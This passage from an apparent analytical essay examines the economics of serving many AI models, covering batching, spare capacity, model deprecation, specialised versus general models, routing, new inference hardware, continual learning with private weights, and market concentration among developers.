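| Rarely used | 733 | 1.35% | 17.7% |
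| Popular | 46 | 98.65% | 82.3% |

Per request, the rarely used models occupied about 16 times as many chips as the popular ones. If the workload covered one hour, as conference slides by Xiang and colleagues describe, each chip reserved for a rarely used model received about 0.12 requests per second, and each chip reserved for a popular model received about 1.9. The lower figure is consistent with the paper, which gives a rate below 0.2. The ratio of 16 is only a rough measure of waste, because the models differ in size and the requests differ in length.

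Offering the rarely used models took up roughly a sixth of Alibaba's chips. They would have occupied about 1% if they had needed as few chips per request as the popular models. Nearly all the traffic went to 46 other models, each with enough requests to keep many chips busy. As the batching formula predicts, variety requires many extra chips per request only among models that few people use.

Alibaba also didn't have to pay for training most of the models that other companies and customers brought to its marketplace. The number of models on offer shows how many are worth serving once trained, which is a much easier test to pass than whether they were worth training.

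### Spare chips and pooling

Popular models need spare chips too, because demand comes in bursts. Suppose a service needs 100 racks on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the operator keeps two standard deviations in reserve. With one model, the operator needs 20 spare racks. If the operator instead divides the traffic among 25 equally popular models whose demand varies independently, each model needs four racks on average, with a standard deviation of two. Each then needs four spare racks, which raises the total reserve to 100.

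In general, dividing traffic among M such models multiplies the reserve by the square root of M. The example exaggerates the problem if demand for all the models rises and falls together, for instance because customers in one region start work at the same time, since a single model would then have needed nearly the same reserve. The example also assumes that a rack can't switch models when demand shifts.

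Aegaeon is a system that lets chips change models very quickly. Simpler methods didn't save Alibaba much. The weights of the models in its workload averaged 25 gigabytes, so a chip with 80 gigabytes could hold only two or three models at once. An operator can also load a model when a request arrives and replace it when the answer is finished, but answers take a long time. If each of M models receives λ requests per second and an answer takes T seconds, the expected number of models in use at any moment is

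M × (1 − e^(−λT))

In Xiang and colleagues' example, each model gets a request about every 27 seconds and takes 17 seconds to answer it. With 100 models, about 46 are busy at any moment, even though together they receive fewer than four requests per second.

Aegaeon switches models in the middle of an answer. It moves the unfinished conversation's KV cache off the chip, loads another model's weights, generates some tokens for a different user and returns to the first user. A switch takes less than a second for models of 7 to 13 billion weights, and users may not notice the pauses because the server sends them already generated text in the meantime. In tests with small models, each decode chip served up to seven models.

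In Alibaba's own service, Aegaeon reduced the number of chips for 47 models from 1,192 to 213. According to Xiang and colleagues, 28 of the models run on one chip each and the other 19 run on four each, so a single copy of every model would take only 104 chips. The original 1,192 must have held many extra copies of each model for busy periods and equipment failures, and most of the saving must have come from sharing these reserves among the models.

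Aegaeon's pooling no longer did better than keeping two models in a chip's memory when Xiang and colleagues required the first token within two seconds and every later token within 20 milliseconds. Aegaeon also doesn't combine requests for different models in one batch, so the chip still reads a rarely used model's weights to serve very few users.

Having many models can even help an operator that can move chips between them. In *The Economics of LLM Inference*, mlechner points out that on a platform with dozens of models, one model's busy period may coincide with another's quiet one. Developers that also do research can run it on their idle chips instead. A company that hosts one or two models for its own staff has neither option, so its chips may be idle every night and weekend.

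### Keeping old models available

An old model that stays in service is also a second model, but the developer has already paid for its training. It is worth keeping if its customers are worth more than it costs to run and maintain.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says this cost grows "roughly linearly with the number of models we serve". The company retires models to make room for new ones, according to its *Model deprecations* page, which listed eight active models in the first half of 2026. Even a developer that regularly retires models was therefore serving many sets of weights at once.

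The batching formula would predict a weaker relationship. Customers who leave an old model usually move to a new one, and their requests still need chips. The developer saves only the unused part of the old model's last replica and some of its reserve. Ten racks of this spare capacity would cost about $13 million a year, while Anthropic's computing expense was $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

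The linear cost must therefore come largely from other things, unless the reserves are much bigger than this. One possible source is engineering, since someone has to test each model on new chips, update its serving software and maintain its safety filters. Anthropic mentions both cost and complexity but publishes no figures for either. Anima, which argues against retiring models, also thinks that most of the cost is in maintaining software, and that an old model needs fewer chips as people stop using it. It adds that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still more popular than many newer models on one large platform when Anthropic retired it. Anima acknowledges the opposing argument that one large pool of chips handles peaks better than several small ones.

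A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* asked how OpenAI could then offer around a hundred models. A cost can rise in proportion to the number of models and still be small for each one. OpenAI also retires models. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) lists GPT-5 and o3 among the models due to disappear in that period, along with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 will have been available for about 16 months, far longer than it was OpenAI's leading model.

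Anthropic has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying subscribers, and to other developers on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. A large developer can evidently afford to keep an old model running if it has a reason to. Storing a model's weights without running it costs much less, and Anthropic has promised to store the weights of every model it has released for as long as the company exists.

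### Paying for training twice

A new model has to justify its training cost as well. Let F be the cost of developing a model and S the cost of serving all its users during its life. With one model, the developer spends F + S. Suppose it adds a second model that costs just as much to develop and serves its share of the users no more cheaply. The total becomes 2F + S, an increase of

F / (F + S)

A second model increases total spending by training's share of the original total. The increase is 50% if training is half of that total and 10% if it is a tenth. Each additional model adds the same amount, so using ten models instead of one would add 90% even if training were only a tenth of the original total.

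A specialised model can recover its training cost if it is cheaper to run. Let S_k be what it would cost to serve one group of users with the general model, v the fraction of that cost a specialised model would save, and F_k the cost of developing the specialised model. It pays when

v × S_k > F_k

F_k may be much smaller than F, because the second model can reuse data, code and research results from the first.

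Take the developer that spends $5 billion on a model and $20 billion on serving 10 quadrillion tokens over four months. Suppose programmers account for 30% of the serving cost, or $6 billion. A code-only model that was 40% cheaper to run would save $2.4 billion. If nearly everything except the final training runs carries over from the first model, the coding model might cost $500 million, and the savings would be almost five times that. If the developer had to spend the full $5 billion again, it would lose money.

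Now suppose lawyers account for 1% of the serving cost, or $200 million. A legal model that was also 40% cheaper to run would save $80 million, far less than the $500 million it cost to train. Even if it cost nothing to run, it would save only $200 million. Lightly modified versions of a shared base are much cheaper to make and can share most of its weights, but they depend on that base staying in service. Customers lost their modified versions when OpenAI shut off 17 model versions in October 2026, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026).

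The legal model could still be worthwhile if lawyers would pay more for better answers. Adding the extra profit R_k gives

v × S_k + R_k > F_k

In this example, R_k would have to exceed $420 million, and the developer would have to earn it before the next general model caught up. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, a general model, set new highs on professional, scientific and legal tests.

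Customers switch models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models have a half-life of six weeks, based on data from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. If this means that a model's use halves every six weeks, its total lifetime use equals 6/ln 2 ≈ 8.7 weeks of use at the starting rate. The coding model's saving would then fall from $2.4 billion to $1.2 billion, still more than twice the model's cost. Vercel's customers may switch faster than most, since they build software and can often change models by editing a line of code.

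### When inference takes a larger share

As serving becomes a larger part of total spending, smaller groups of users can justify a model of their own. Let φ be training's share of spending with one model, and a the cost of the specialised model as a fraction of F. The condition then becomes

group's share of serving > (a/v) × φ/(1 − φ)

The table assumes, as before, that a specialised model saves 40% of the serving cost.

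| Training's share of spending | Added cost of a second model that saves nothing | Smallest group, if the specialised model costs 0.1F | Smallest group, if it costs F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% of serving | none |
| 20% | 20% | 6% of serving | 63% of serving |
| 10% | 10% | 3% of serving | 28% of serving |

If training is half of the spending, a specialised model that costs a tenth of F can be worth building for each of at most four equal groups. If training is a tenth of the spending, the limit rises to 36 groups.

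But training's share may not fall as use grows, because heavier use also makes it worthwhile to train better models. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, useful output is proportional to I × T^c, where I is the compute spent on inference, T is the compute spent on training and c is often around 1. If a developer splits both budgets equally between two unrelated models, their combined output is

2 × (I/2) × (T/2)^c = I × T^c / 2^c

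When c equals 1, the developer loses half its output at any scale. Each specialised model would have to be twice as productive as a general model with the same training to make up for the loss.

Reuse makes a large difference here too. If 90% of the training compute benefits both models and the developer splits only the remaining 10%, each model benefits from 95% of T, so a modest advantage from specialisation would be enough to justify the second model. How much training compute two models can share is therefore at least as important as inference's share of the bill.

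### Why developers sell several sizes

Leading developers sell several models at once, and the main difference between them is usually how much they cost to run. Anthropic has sold its models in tiers called Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced a flagship called Sol, a balanced model for everyday work called Terra, and a fast, cheap model called Luna. Their output cost $30, $15 and $6 per million tokens, respectively, according to an announcement quoted by Willison (2026).

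The range has since widened. OpenAI priced GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million output tokens, GPT-6 Sol at $10 and GPT-6 Luna at 50 cents, according to Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026). The largest model's output tokens cost 100 times as much as the smallest's.

Smaller models pass the test easily because v is large. According to OpenAI's figures in Newsroom America, GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost. If the developer's own costs differ by the same ratio, Sol saves 80% on every task it can do as well as Astra. If Sol cost $500 million to develop, it would pay once it took over work that would have cost $625 million on Astra, or about 3% of the $20 billion serving bill in the example. Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, because OpenAI may earn a higher margin on the model with fewer competitors.

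A smaller second model saves more than a specialised one the same size as the original. The smaller model needs less arithmetic for every token, and its developer can often train it cheaply by distilling the original. The specialised model needs as much arithmetic per token as the original, so it can save only by giving shorter answers or failing less often.

A new small model can also make an existing large one unnecessary. In September 2026, DeepSeek announced that it would retire V4 Pro and send all of that model's requests to the smaller V4.1 Flash, as The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) reports. Flash's output price was about a third of V4 Pro's, and DeepSeek said Flash did better across the company's own tests. If that was right, V4 Pro was no longer worth running for any group of users. DeepSeek still planned a V4.1 Pro, so it hadn't abandoned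 having two sizes, but it gave no release date.

### Sending each request to the right model

A second model saves money only if the right requests reach it. Customers can choose for themselves, or software can choose for them, which is known as routing. Suppose a router sends a fraction q of requests to a small model that costs k times as much to run as the large one. A fraction e of those answers isn't good enough, and the large model has to do the work again. Relative to using the large model for everything, the cost is

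1 − q + q × (k + e)

If the router sends 80% of requests to a model that costs a fifth as much, and the original model has to redo a tenth of those, the total cost is 44% of the original. The developer saves money as long as k + e is less than 1, where k is the small model's cost as a fraction of the original model's and e is the fraction of its requests that fail. In this example, the small model could fail on almost 80% of its requests and routing would still save money.

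The formula leaves out the cost of finding the failures. If nobody notices a bad answer, the developer saves money and the customer gets worse service. The formula also assumes that requests are separate. In a long agent session, switching models means processing the whole context again, so it makes more sense to choose a model at the start or pass a self-contained task to a sub-agent.

Anthropic used automatic routing in Claude Fable 5 for safety rather than to save money. When a filter flagged a request about cybersecurity, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it, and biology requests went to Opus 5, according to claudefa.st (2026). This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic told users about the switch to Opus 4.8 and charged them that model's rate, which was half of Fable 5's, according to Finout. One product can therefore run on several sets of weights. These figures don't show whether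 routing by difficulty works as well, because a router has to judge how hard a task is before any model has tried it.

### Models trained for one kind of work

Coding is the most likely subject for a specialised model, because the market is large and software can check many of the answers. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex as coding models alongside its general ones. When GitHub removed a small model, Raptor Mini, from its Copilot coding assistant in September 2026, it suggested another coding model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, as the replacement (GitHub, 2026).

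OpenAI's coding models are weaker evidence for separate training than they may seem. Judging by their names, they seem to share a base with the general models of the same number, so their additional training probably cost far less than F. OpenAI also now offers general models for the same work. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents both as models for OpenAI's coding product, Codex, as well as for ChatGPT and other companies' software. A likely explanation is that the general models had become so good at code that a separate model would add little.

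OpenAI has also sold two research models called GPT-5.5 Rosalind. OpenAI lists both at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The general GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30, according to Finout. If the prices reflect running costs, v is small, at most a sixth even for output. Such a model has to earn back its training cost mainly through R_k, by giving researchers answers they can't get from the general model.

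## Could new chips or continual learning favour separate weights?

The extreme case of dividing traffic is a model with only one user. A private copy of Kimi K2.6 needs three GB200 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, a million tokens from it cost about $12, compared with 10 cents on a busy shared rack. If the user works for one hour a day and nobody else can use the chips in between, each token costs almost 3,000 times as much as on the shared rack, up from 120 times.

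A private copy of a dense model costs even more. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a model with 1.6 trillion weights on 20 H100s, where just reading the weights takes 27 milliseconds per token. At the same rent, a million tokens would cost about $300.

### How fast bandwidth would have to grow

The critical batch size, b* = pC/2B, is about 300 on both the H100 and the GB200. Batching would lose its value if b* fell to 1, which would require bandwidth to grow 300-fold relative to arithmetic speed. A mixture of experts would require the same growth, because serving a lone user means loading only the experts used for each token.

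Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips grows 4.1-fold a year and their total computing capacity 3.4-fold. If both trends continued, the ratio would rise by 21% a year:

years = ln 300 / ln(4.1/3.4) ≈ 30

The answer is sensitive to small changes in the growth rates.

| Bandwidth growth per year | Compute growth per year | Years until b* is 30 | Years until b* is 1 |
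|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0-fold | 3.4-fold | 14 | 35 |
| 4.1-fold | 3.4-fold | 12 | 30 |
| 4.5-fold | 3.3-fold | 7 | 18 |
| 4.1-fold | 2.6-fold | 5 | 13 |

The bandwidth figures of 4.0 and 4.5 are the ends of Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval, and 3.3 is another Epoch AI estimate of compute growth. The last row mixes two periods, combining the long-run bandwidth trend with the most recent year's growth in 8-bit computing capacity.

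Individual chips have developed in the opposite direction. The venture capital firm Wing VC reports in *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* that from Nvidia's A100 to its Rubin chip, low-precision arithmetic became at least 56 times as fast, while memory bandwidth increased only 11-fold. With the same number of bytes per weight, b* would have risen fivefold. Even if weights shrank from 16 bits to 4 over that time, b* rose by about 30%.

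The worldwide totals can still shift towards bandwidth when customers change which chips they buy. The H200, for example, has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster memory. Such a change happens once and can't continue for 30 years, so the table's dates are probably too early.

A manufacturer could also lower b* by leaving out arithmetic units, but this would hardly help. Epoch AI found that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while the share for logic dies, which do the arithmetic, stayed at 13% to 14%. Removing nine tenths of the arithmetic units would lower b* to about 30 and save perhaps an eighth of the component cost, but the private copy would run no faster.

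### Why memory size matters more than speed

Bandwidth is only part of what a private copy uses. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, argue that the usual analysis of speed limits leaves out memory capacity, and they propose measuring the memory that each request occupies. For weights of W bytes, a batch of b requests and L tokens of context with k bytes of cache each, this is

memory per request = W/b + kL

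A coding agent with 142,000 tokens of context has a 5-gigabyte cache. If 2,600 such agents share a rack, each occupies about 5.2 gigabytes, including its share of the weights. An agent with its own copy of Kimi K2.6 occupies 505 gigabytes, about a hundred times as much. But it reads only about four times as much per token, with 16 gigabytes of weights and 5 of cache, compared with 5.2 gigabytes for an agent that shares the model.

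Assuming the losses Epoch AI considers realistic, the 2,600 agents sharing a rack generate about 31,000 tokens per second in total. The same rack can hold 24 private copies of the model, which together generate about 3,000 tokens per second. For agents with long contexts, sharing gives about ten times the output, rather than 120 times.

Faster memory alone wouldn't close this gap, because the rack would still hold only 24 private copies. Epoch AI puts the total memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 at 70 million terabytes per second, about as much as 120,000 GB200 racks have. If those chips have the same ratio of memory capacity to bandwidth as a GB200 rack, they could hold about 3 million private copies of Kimi K2.6, with no memory left for any other model.

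### Chips that keep weights in on-chip memory

The chip company Groq puts memory on the processor, next to the arithmetic units, where it is far faster but takes up much more silicon. In late 2025 Groq granted Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its technology, and Groq's founder and president moved to Nvidia. Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* puts the deal at $20 billion. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that the resulting product, the Groq 3 LPX rack, was in full production.

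Each Groq 3 chip reads 150 terabytes per second, compared with 22 for a Rubin GPU, according to More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin With Groq’s LPX to Break Into Inference* gives its speed as 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 8 bits. For a dense model this gives

b* = 1 × 1.2 × 10¹⁵ / (2 × 150 × 10¹²) = 4

By this measure the chip is already most of the way to a batch of one, but it holds only 500 megabytes. A trillion weights at one byte each need 2,000 chips, or about eight racks, which agrees with the count in 凤凰网's *AMD出手收购Taalas* (2026), a Chinese news report. Six GB200 chips could hold the same model. Eight racks is too much hardware to dedicate to one person, so a large model on these chips needs many users even though each chip needs only a small batch.

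The small memory also affects how users share the hardware. Erdil notes that it makes pipelining more relevant. In pipelining, each group of chips holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group. A user's token is in only one group at a time, so the other groups are idle unless they are processing other users' tokens.

Customers of such chips mainly pay for speed. NVIDIA reports that Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second on an LPX rack running Gemma 4 31B, a dense model, with 100,000 tokens of context. At two bytes per weight, generating one user's answer at that speed means reading weights at no more than about 213 terabytes per second. That is about half a percent of the rack's total bandwidth, which NVIDIA lists as 40,000 terabytes per second.

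NVIDIA sells the LPX as an addition to its GPU racks. In one configuration, the GPUs compute attention and keep every user's KV cache in their larger memory, while the Groq chips hold the model's remaining layers. This arrangement keeps private data in the cheaper GPU memory and puts shared weights in the more expensive Groq memory, which works well only if many users use the same weights.

Cerebras, another chip company, makes a single processor from a whole wafer of silicon. *Cerebras Inference* (Willison, 2024) describes a chip with 44 gigabytes of memory that is 57 times the size of an H100. It generated 1,800 tokens per second running Llama 3.1 8B. Per unit of area, the chip has about a hundredth of the memory that comes with an H100. Kimi K2.6 would need twelve wafers, so here too a private copy ties up a lot of very fast hardware.

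### Models wired into the chip

Taalas, a startup in Toronto, builds a model's weights into the chip's circuits, so the chip can run only that model. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, by the company's chief executive, Bajic, reports that its first chip, the HC1, runs Llama 3.1 8B and generates 17,000 tokens per second for one user. Bajic says the chip costs a twentieth as much to build as existing systems and uses a tenth of the power. These are the company's own figures for a small model, and Bajic acknowledges that storing the weights in 3 and 6 bits made the model's answers somewhat worse.

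In this design, no weights have to travel from memory, so sharing reads saves nothing. A single user can get the chip's full speed without wasting bandwidth. But the chip still costs money when idle, and almost 500 users could take turns on an HC1 at 35 tokens per second each.

The design also makes separate weights much more expensive because each new model needs new chips, although CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) reports that only two of more than 100 manufacturing layers change. The second version, HC2, holds about 20 billion weights, so a trillion-weight model needs 50 chips. Each chip holds a different part of the model, so each needs its own version of the two layers. If each version cost $2 million to prepare, one user's private model would cost $100 million before manufacturing. Spread over 10,000 identical sets of 50 chips, the same cost would be $10,000 per set.

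Wired chips also give developers a reason to change models less often. Taalas needs two months to turn a model into a chip, and GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only four months. Customers would have to keep using an older model long enough to cover the cost of the hardware.

AMD agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026). 凤凰网 reports that GPUs could process the input while Taalas chips generate the output, or that customers could test a model on GPUs and move it to wired chips once satisfied. Taalas planned to deploy a leading-edge language model on HC2 this winter, which would be a better test of the method than an 8-billion-weight model from 2024.

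The HC1 still allows some individual differences. It accepts low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour, and stores them in ordinary memory beside the KV cache.

### Phones, laptops and robots

A personal device usually serves one person, so it can't batch requests from many users. Running a model on it can still be worthwhile if the person already owns the hardware. In November 2026 Willison was running Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop. At half a byte per weight, a dense model of that size takes up 13.5 gigabytes, and a laptop that reads 400 gigabytes per second from memory can generate about 30 tokens per second.

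If the laptop draws 50 watts and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, generating a million tokens uses about 9 cents of electricity. That is less than a fifth of the 50 cents OpenAI charges for the same amount of output from GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model. But if the owner paid $500 extra for enough memory and uses the model for an hour a day over three years, the hardware adds more than $4 per million tokens. Local inference is therefore cheap only when the owner already has suitable hardware that would otherwise be idle.

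Other reasons to run a model locally don't depend on the cost per token. A lawyer may be unwilling to let a client's documents leave the office. A robot that has to correct its grip within 20 milliseconds can't wait 50 milliseconds for an answer from a data centre, and it may have to work without a connection. It could still send less urgent decisions, such as planning the day's work, to a larger shared model.

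Separate devices can all run the same weights. A phone maker can train one small model and copy it to every phone it sells, which spreads the training cost over all of them. But since a phone doesn't batch requests from different users, giving its owner different weights adds nothing to the cost of running the model. Private weights would cost least for small models on personal devices.

### If each user's model kept learning

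In continual learning, a model's weights keep changing after release as it gains experience. After a year of working for a company, an agent might know the company's software the way a long-serving employee does. If agents learned separately, their weights would diverge, and they could no longer share a replica or the KV cache of common instructions.

Storing a private copy's 500 gigabytes on solid-state drives would cost only $50 if a gigabyte costs 10 cents. The computation for learning is also cheap. Training Kimi K2.6 on the 500,000 tokens an agent might write in an hour takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, or roughly 24 cents at the rate of $250 million for 10²⁶ FLOP. Memory is a bigger problem. A common training method keeps about 16 bytes per weight in memory while it runs, which for K2.6 is 16 terabytes, more than a GB200 rack holds.

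Running the private copy costs the most. The table compares ways for the coding agent to remember what it has learned, assuming Epoch AI's realistic losses and a rent of $2 per chip-hour. It leaves out speculative decoding and the cost of processing new input.

| Where the agent keeps what it has learned | Memory per agent, besides shared weights | Agents per rack | Cost per million output tokens |
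|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere beyond its current context | 5 GB | 2,600 | $1.30 |
| 10,000 tokens of notes | 5.3 GB | 2,400 | $1.40 |
| A 2 GB adapter | 7 GB | 1,800 | $1.80 |
| Its own full set of weights | 505 GB | 24 | $13 |

### Notes and adapters

An agent can keep notes on what it has learned and read them at the start of its next task. The notes take up only tens of kilobytes, and users can read and correct them. They also remain useful when the developer replaces the model, while private weights don't. A developer that used private weights and released a new model every few months would therefore have to keep a record of each agent's experience anyway and teach it to every new model. Zhao and Liu expect agents' long-term memory to grow in stores of KV cache, databases and files, all of which work with shared weights.

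Reading notes takes a lot of memory bandwidth if the agent needs many of them. A private copy reads 16 gigabytes of weights for each token it generates, and a cache of notes, at 35 kilobytes per token, reaches that size at about 460,000 tokens. Zhao and Liu report that the context of coding agents can quickly reach 300,000 tokens and sometimes exceeds a million. If an agent needed a million tokens of notes at every step, knowledge stored in the weights would take less bandwidth to use, although a private copy would still occupy 14 times as much memory as the notes' cache. Searching the notes and loading only the relevant ones avoids most of this reading, but works less well for skills that are hard to put into words.

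An adapter is a compromise between notes and private weights. Instead of changing a large matrix of weights W, training adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B. For an input x, the model computes

(W + AB)x = Wx + A(Bx)

The server can calculate Wx for all its users together, reading W only once, and add each user's small correction separately. If W has 8,000 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 16, the correction needs 256,000 numbers instead of 64 million. A 2-gigabyte adapter raises the cost of the long-context agent by about 40%, while a full private copy raises it tenfold. An adapter's small size limits how much it can change the model, and users whose adapters alter the attention layers can't share cached instructions.

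### Pooling what many instances learn

Developers can also train one model on the experience of many instances. Suppose a million agents each write 500,000 tokens a day. Training one model on all those tokens would cost about $240,000 a day and take the same amount of computation as training each agent separately on its own tokens. Running the agents on shared weights would cost about $640,000 a day, while running a million private copies would cost about $6.6 million a day, even if each copy used chips only while it was working.

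Pooling also lets every instance benefit from what the others learn. If 1% of a million instances each discover something useful to the rest on a given day, every instance gains 10,000 lessons instead of at most one. A developer with private copies would pay to discover many of the same things repeatedly.

The developer has to choose carefully what to pool, because one customer's secrets could appear in another customer's answers, and two companies may need an agent to follow opposite rules. Training on new material can also damage the model's existing abilities, so the developer needs to test each update before releasing it. Averaging the weight changes from separate copies takes less compute than training on their records, but conflicting changes can cancel out. A sensible division would put general skills into the shared weights and leave private facts in notes or adapters.

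Private weights become much more affordable when a whole company shares them. An eight-chip GB200 server has enough memory for Kimi K2.6 and about 200 of the long-context agents. It would generate about 2,400 tokens per second in total, at roughly $1.85 per million, which is 45% more than they would cost on a full shared rack. A company might well pay that much more for agents that had learned its business.

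## Do these costs lead to few models or many?

A large developer can afford several models, but the number of models in the world also depends on how many developers can afford to compete. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one supplier can serve all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Piped water is the standard example, because a second company would have to dig up the same streets to reach the same houses.

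Developing a model has a high fixed cost, and serving it has a low marginal cost. If another developer trains its own model to serve some of the same customers, total spending rises by the development cost F, and serving costs don't fall.

Customers may still pay enough to support several developers. At a price of p and a marginal cost of c per token, sales of Q tokens leave (p − c)Q to pay for development, so

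number of developers the market can support = (p − c)Q / F

At a price of $11.56 per million tokens, with c at $2 and F at $5 billion, a market of 1 quadrillion tokens leaves $9.6 billion to cover F, which is enough for one developer but not quite for two. A market of 10 quadrillion tokens could support 19. In practice, the number of developers grows much more slowly than the market. Competition lowers the price, and at $3 per million tokens the larger market would support only two developers. Heavier use also makes it worthwhile to spend more on training, and if F rises in proportion to sales, the number of developers doesn't grow at all.

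According to Anthropic's accounts, its revenue exceeded its cost of revenue by $13.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and it spent $9.7 billion on R&D. That surplus could have paid for the R&D of 1.4 developers that each spent as much as Anthropic.

### Will one developer win the whole market?

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, point out that developers of general models also have economies of scope. The same model can edit text, plan a holiday and check code, so adapting it to each industry adds only a small fixed cost. Because the cost of a leading model was rising so fast, they saw "a growing force towards natural monopoly". But the market was growing too, and they could not tell whether the cost or the market would grow faster.

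AI can be compared with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, until one or a few survivors could charge monopoly prices. AI developers have similar economies of scale, and their customers may also be slow to switch. But a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins, whereas a social network becomes more useful with every member. Data from users helps to improve a model but isn't the main source of its quality. Unlike the platforms, the leading AI developer can use its best model to build the next one faster. If progress doesn't become too difficult, its lead could keep growing.

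Rivals have so far kept up with OpenAI. In the first version of their paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Korinek and Vipra saw a role for regulating developers like utilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 had no close competitor then. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that users rated above the original GPT-4. One of them, xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months.

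In 2024, many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models, but by 2026 at least one leading developer, Anthropic, had high margins. Margins that high can pay for several expensive models, and they give other developers a reason to keep competing.

### What keeps other models in use

Customers don't all prefer the same model. Based on the ratings that Korinek and Vipra cite, users would have preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's in about 55% of direct comparisons in late 2024, and Google's in the other 45%. Some of those choices were probably due to chance, but if different models suit different people or tasks, customers gain from having both. Epoch AI also suggests that Chinese developers may be competing to offer cheap models rather than the most capable ones.

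Governments support rivals for their own reasons. The United States, the European Union and China have each committed tens of billions of dollars to domestic chip production, partly to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), American organisations released 50 notable models in 2025, Chinese organisations 30 and South Korean ones 5. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If everyone bought the best model, the Chinese ones would have few customers.

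Open-weight models limit how long a leader can charge a high price. By Epoch AI's overall measure of ability, the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones in October 2025, and four months behind on average from January to May 2026. The gap also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months as of October 2026.

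But open weights add suppliers rather than models. If fifty companies offer Kimi K2.6, customers can choose between fifty sellers of the same weights. A company that can download a good model also has less reason to train its own. And someone still has to pay for the training. Epoch AI notes that Meta and Alibaba, which had both released major open models, have since moved towards closed ones, while Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success.

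Because models are replaced quickly, a developer that has fallen behind gets another chance with its next model. Google, for example, was slow to develop chatbots but had reached the top of the rankings by 2024. Larger developers still have an advantage, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. As training becomes cheaper, more developers can reach any given level of ability, but the biggest spenders can use the same improvements to reach a higher one. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but by then the leading developers had moved on to harder problems.

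Replacement also gives developers less time to recover F, and this is hardest on small developers. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI as part of a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing played an important part in all three.

### How many models there are

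Regulators have a practical reason to count large models, because the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above that threshold and another 22 that might be. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months.

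Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of frontier AI models up to 2028. They assumed that compute for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that developers would use 30% to 40% of it to train models they release. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same pattern as from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a similar method but starts from spending on the largest training run.

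| Models included | Number |
|---|---|
| Notable models released in 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 95 |
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) | 103 to 306, median 165 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) | 45 to 148, median 81 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 (Epoch AI) | 61 to 528, median 235 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run, released per year (Kumar and Manning) | median 14 to 16 |

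The totals rise quickly mainly because the thresholds stay fixed while training runs get larger. The last row is a better guide to how many models compete near the top, and Kumar and Manning expect that number to stay almost level until 2028. The forecasts for the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold may be too high. Epoch AI's median forecast was about 30 models above it by the start of 2027, but most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

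These counts leave out most variants. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. By contrast, Stanford HAI's chart of uploads to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, adds up to about 1.2 million in 2025. Few of those get much use, and the 200 most popular models in a given week account for about half of all downloads.

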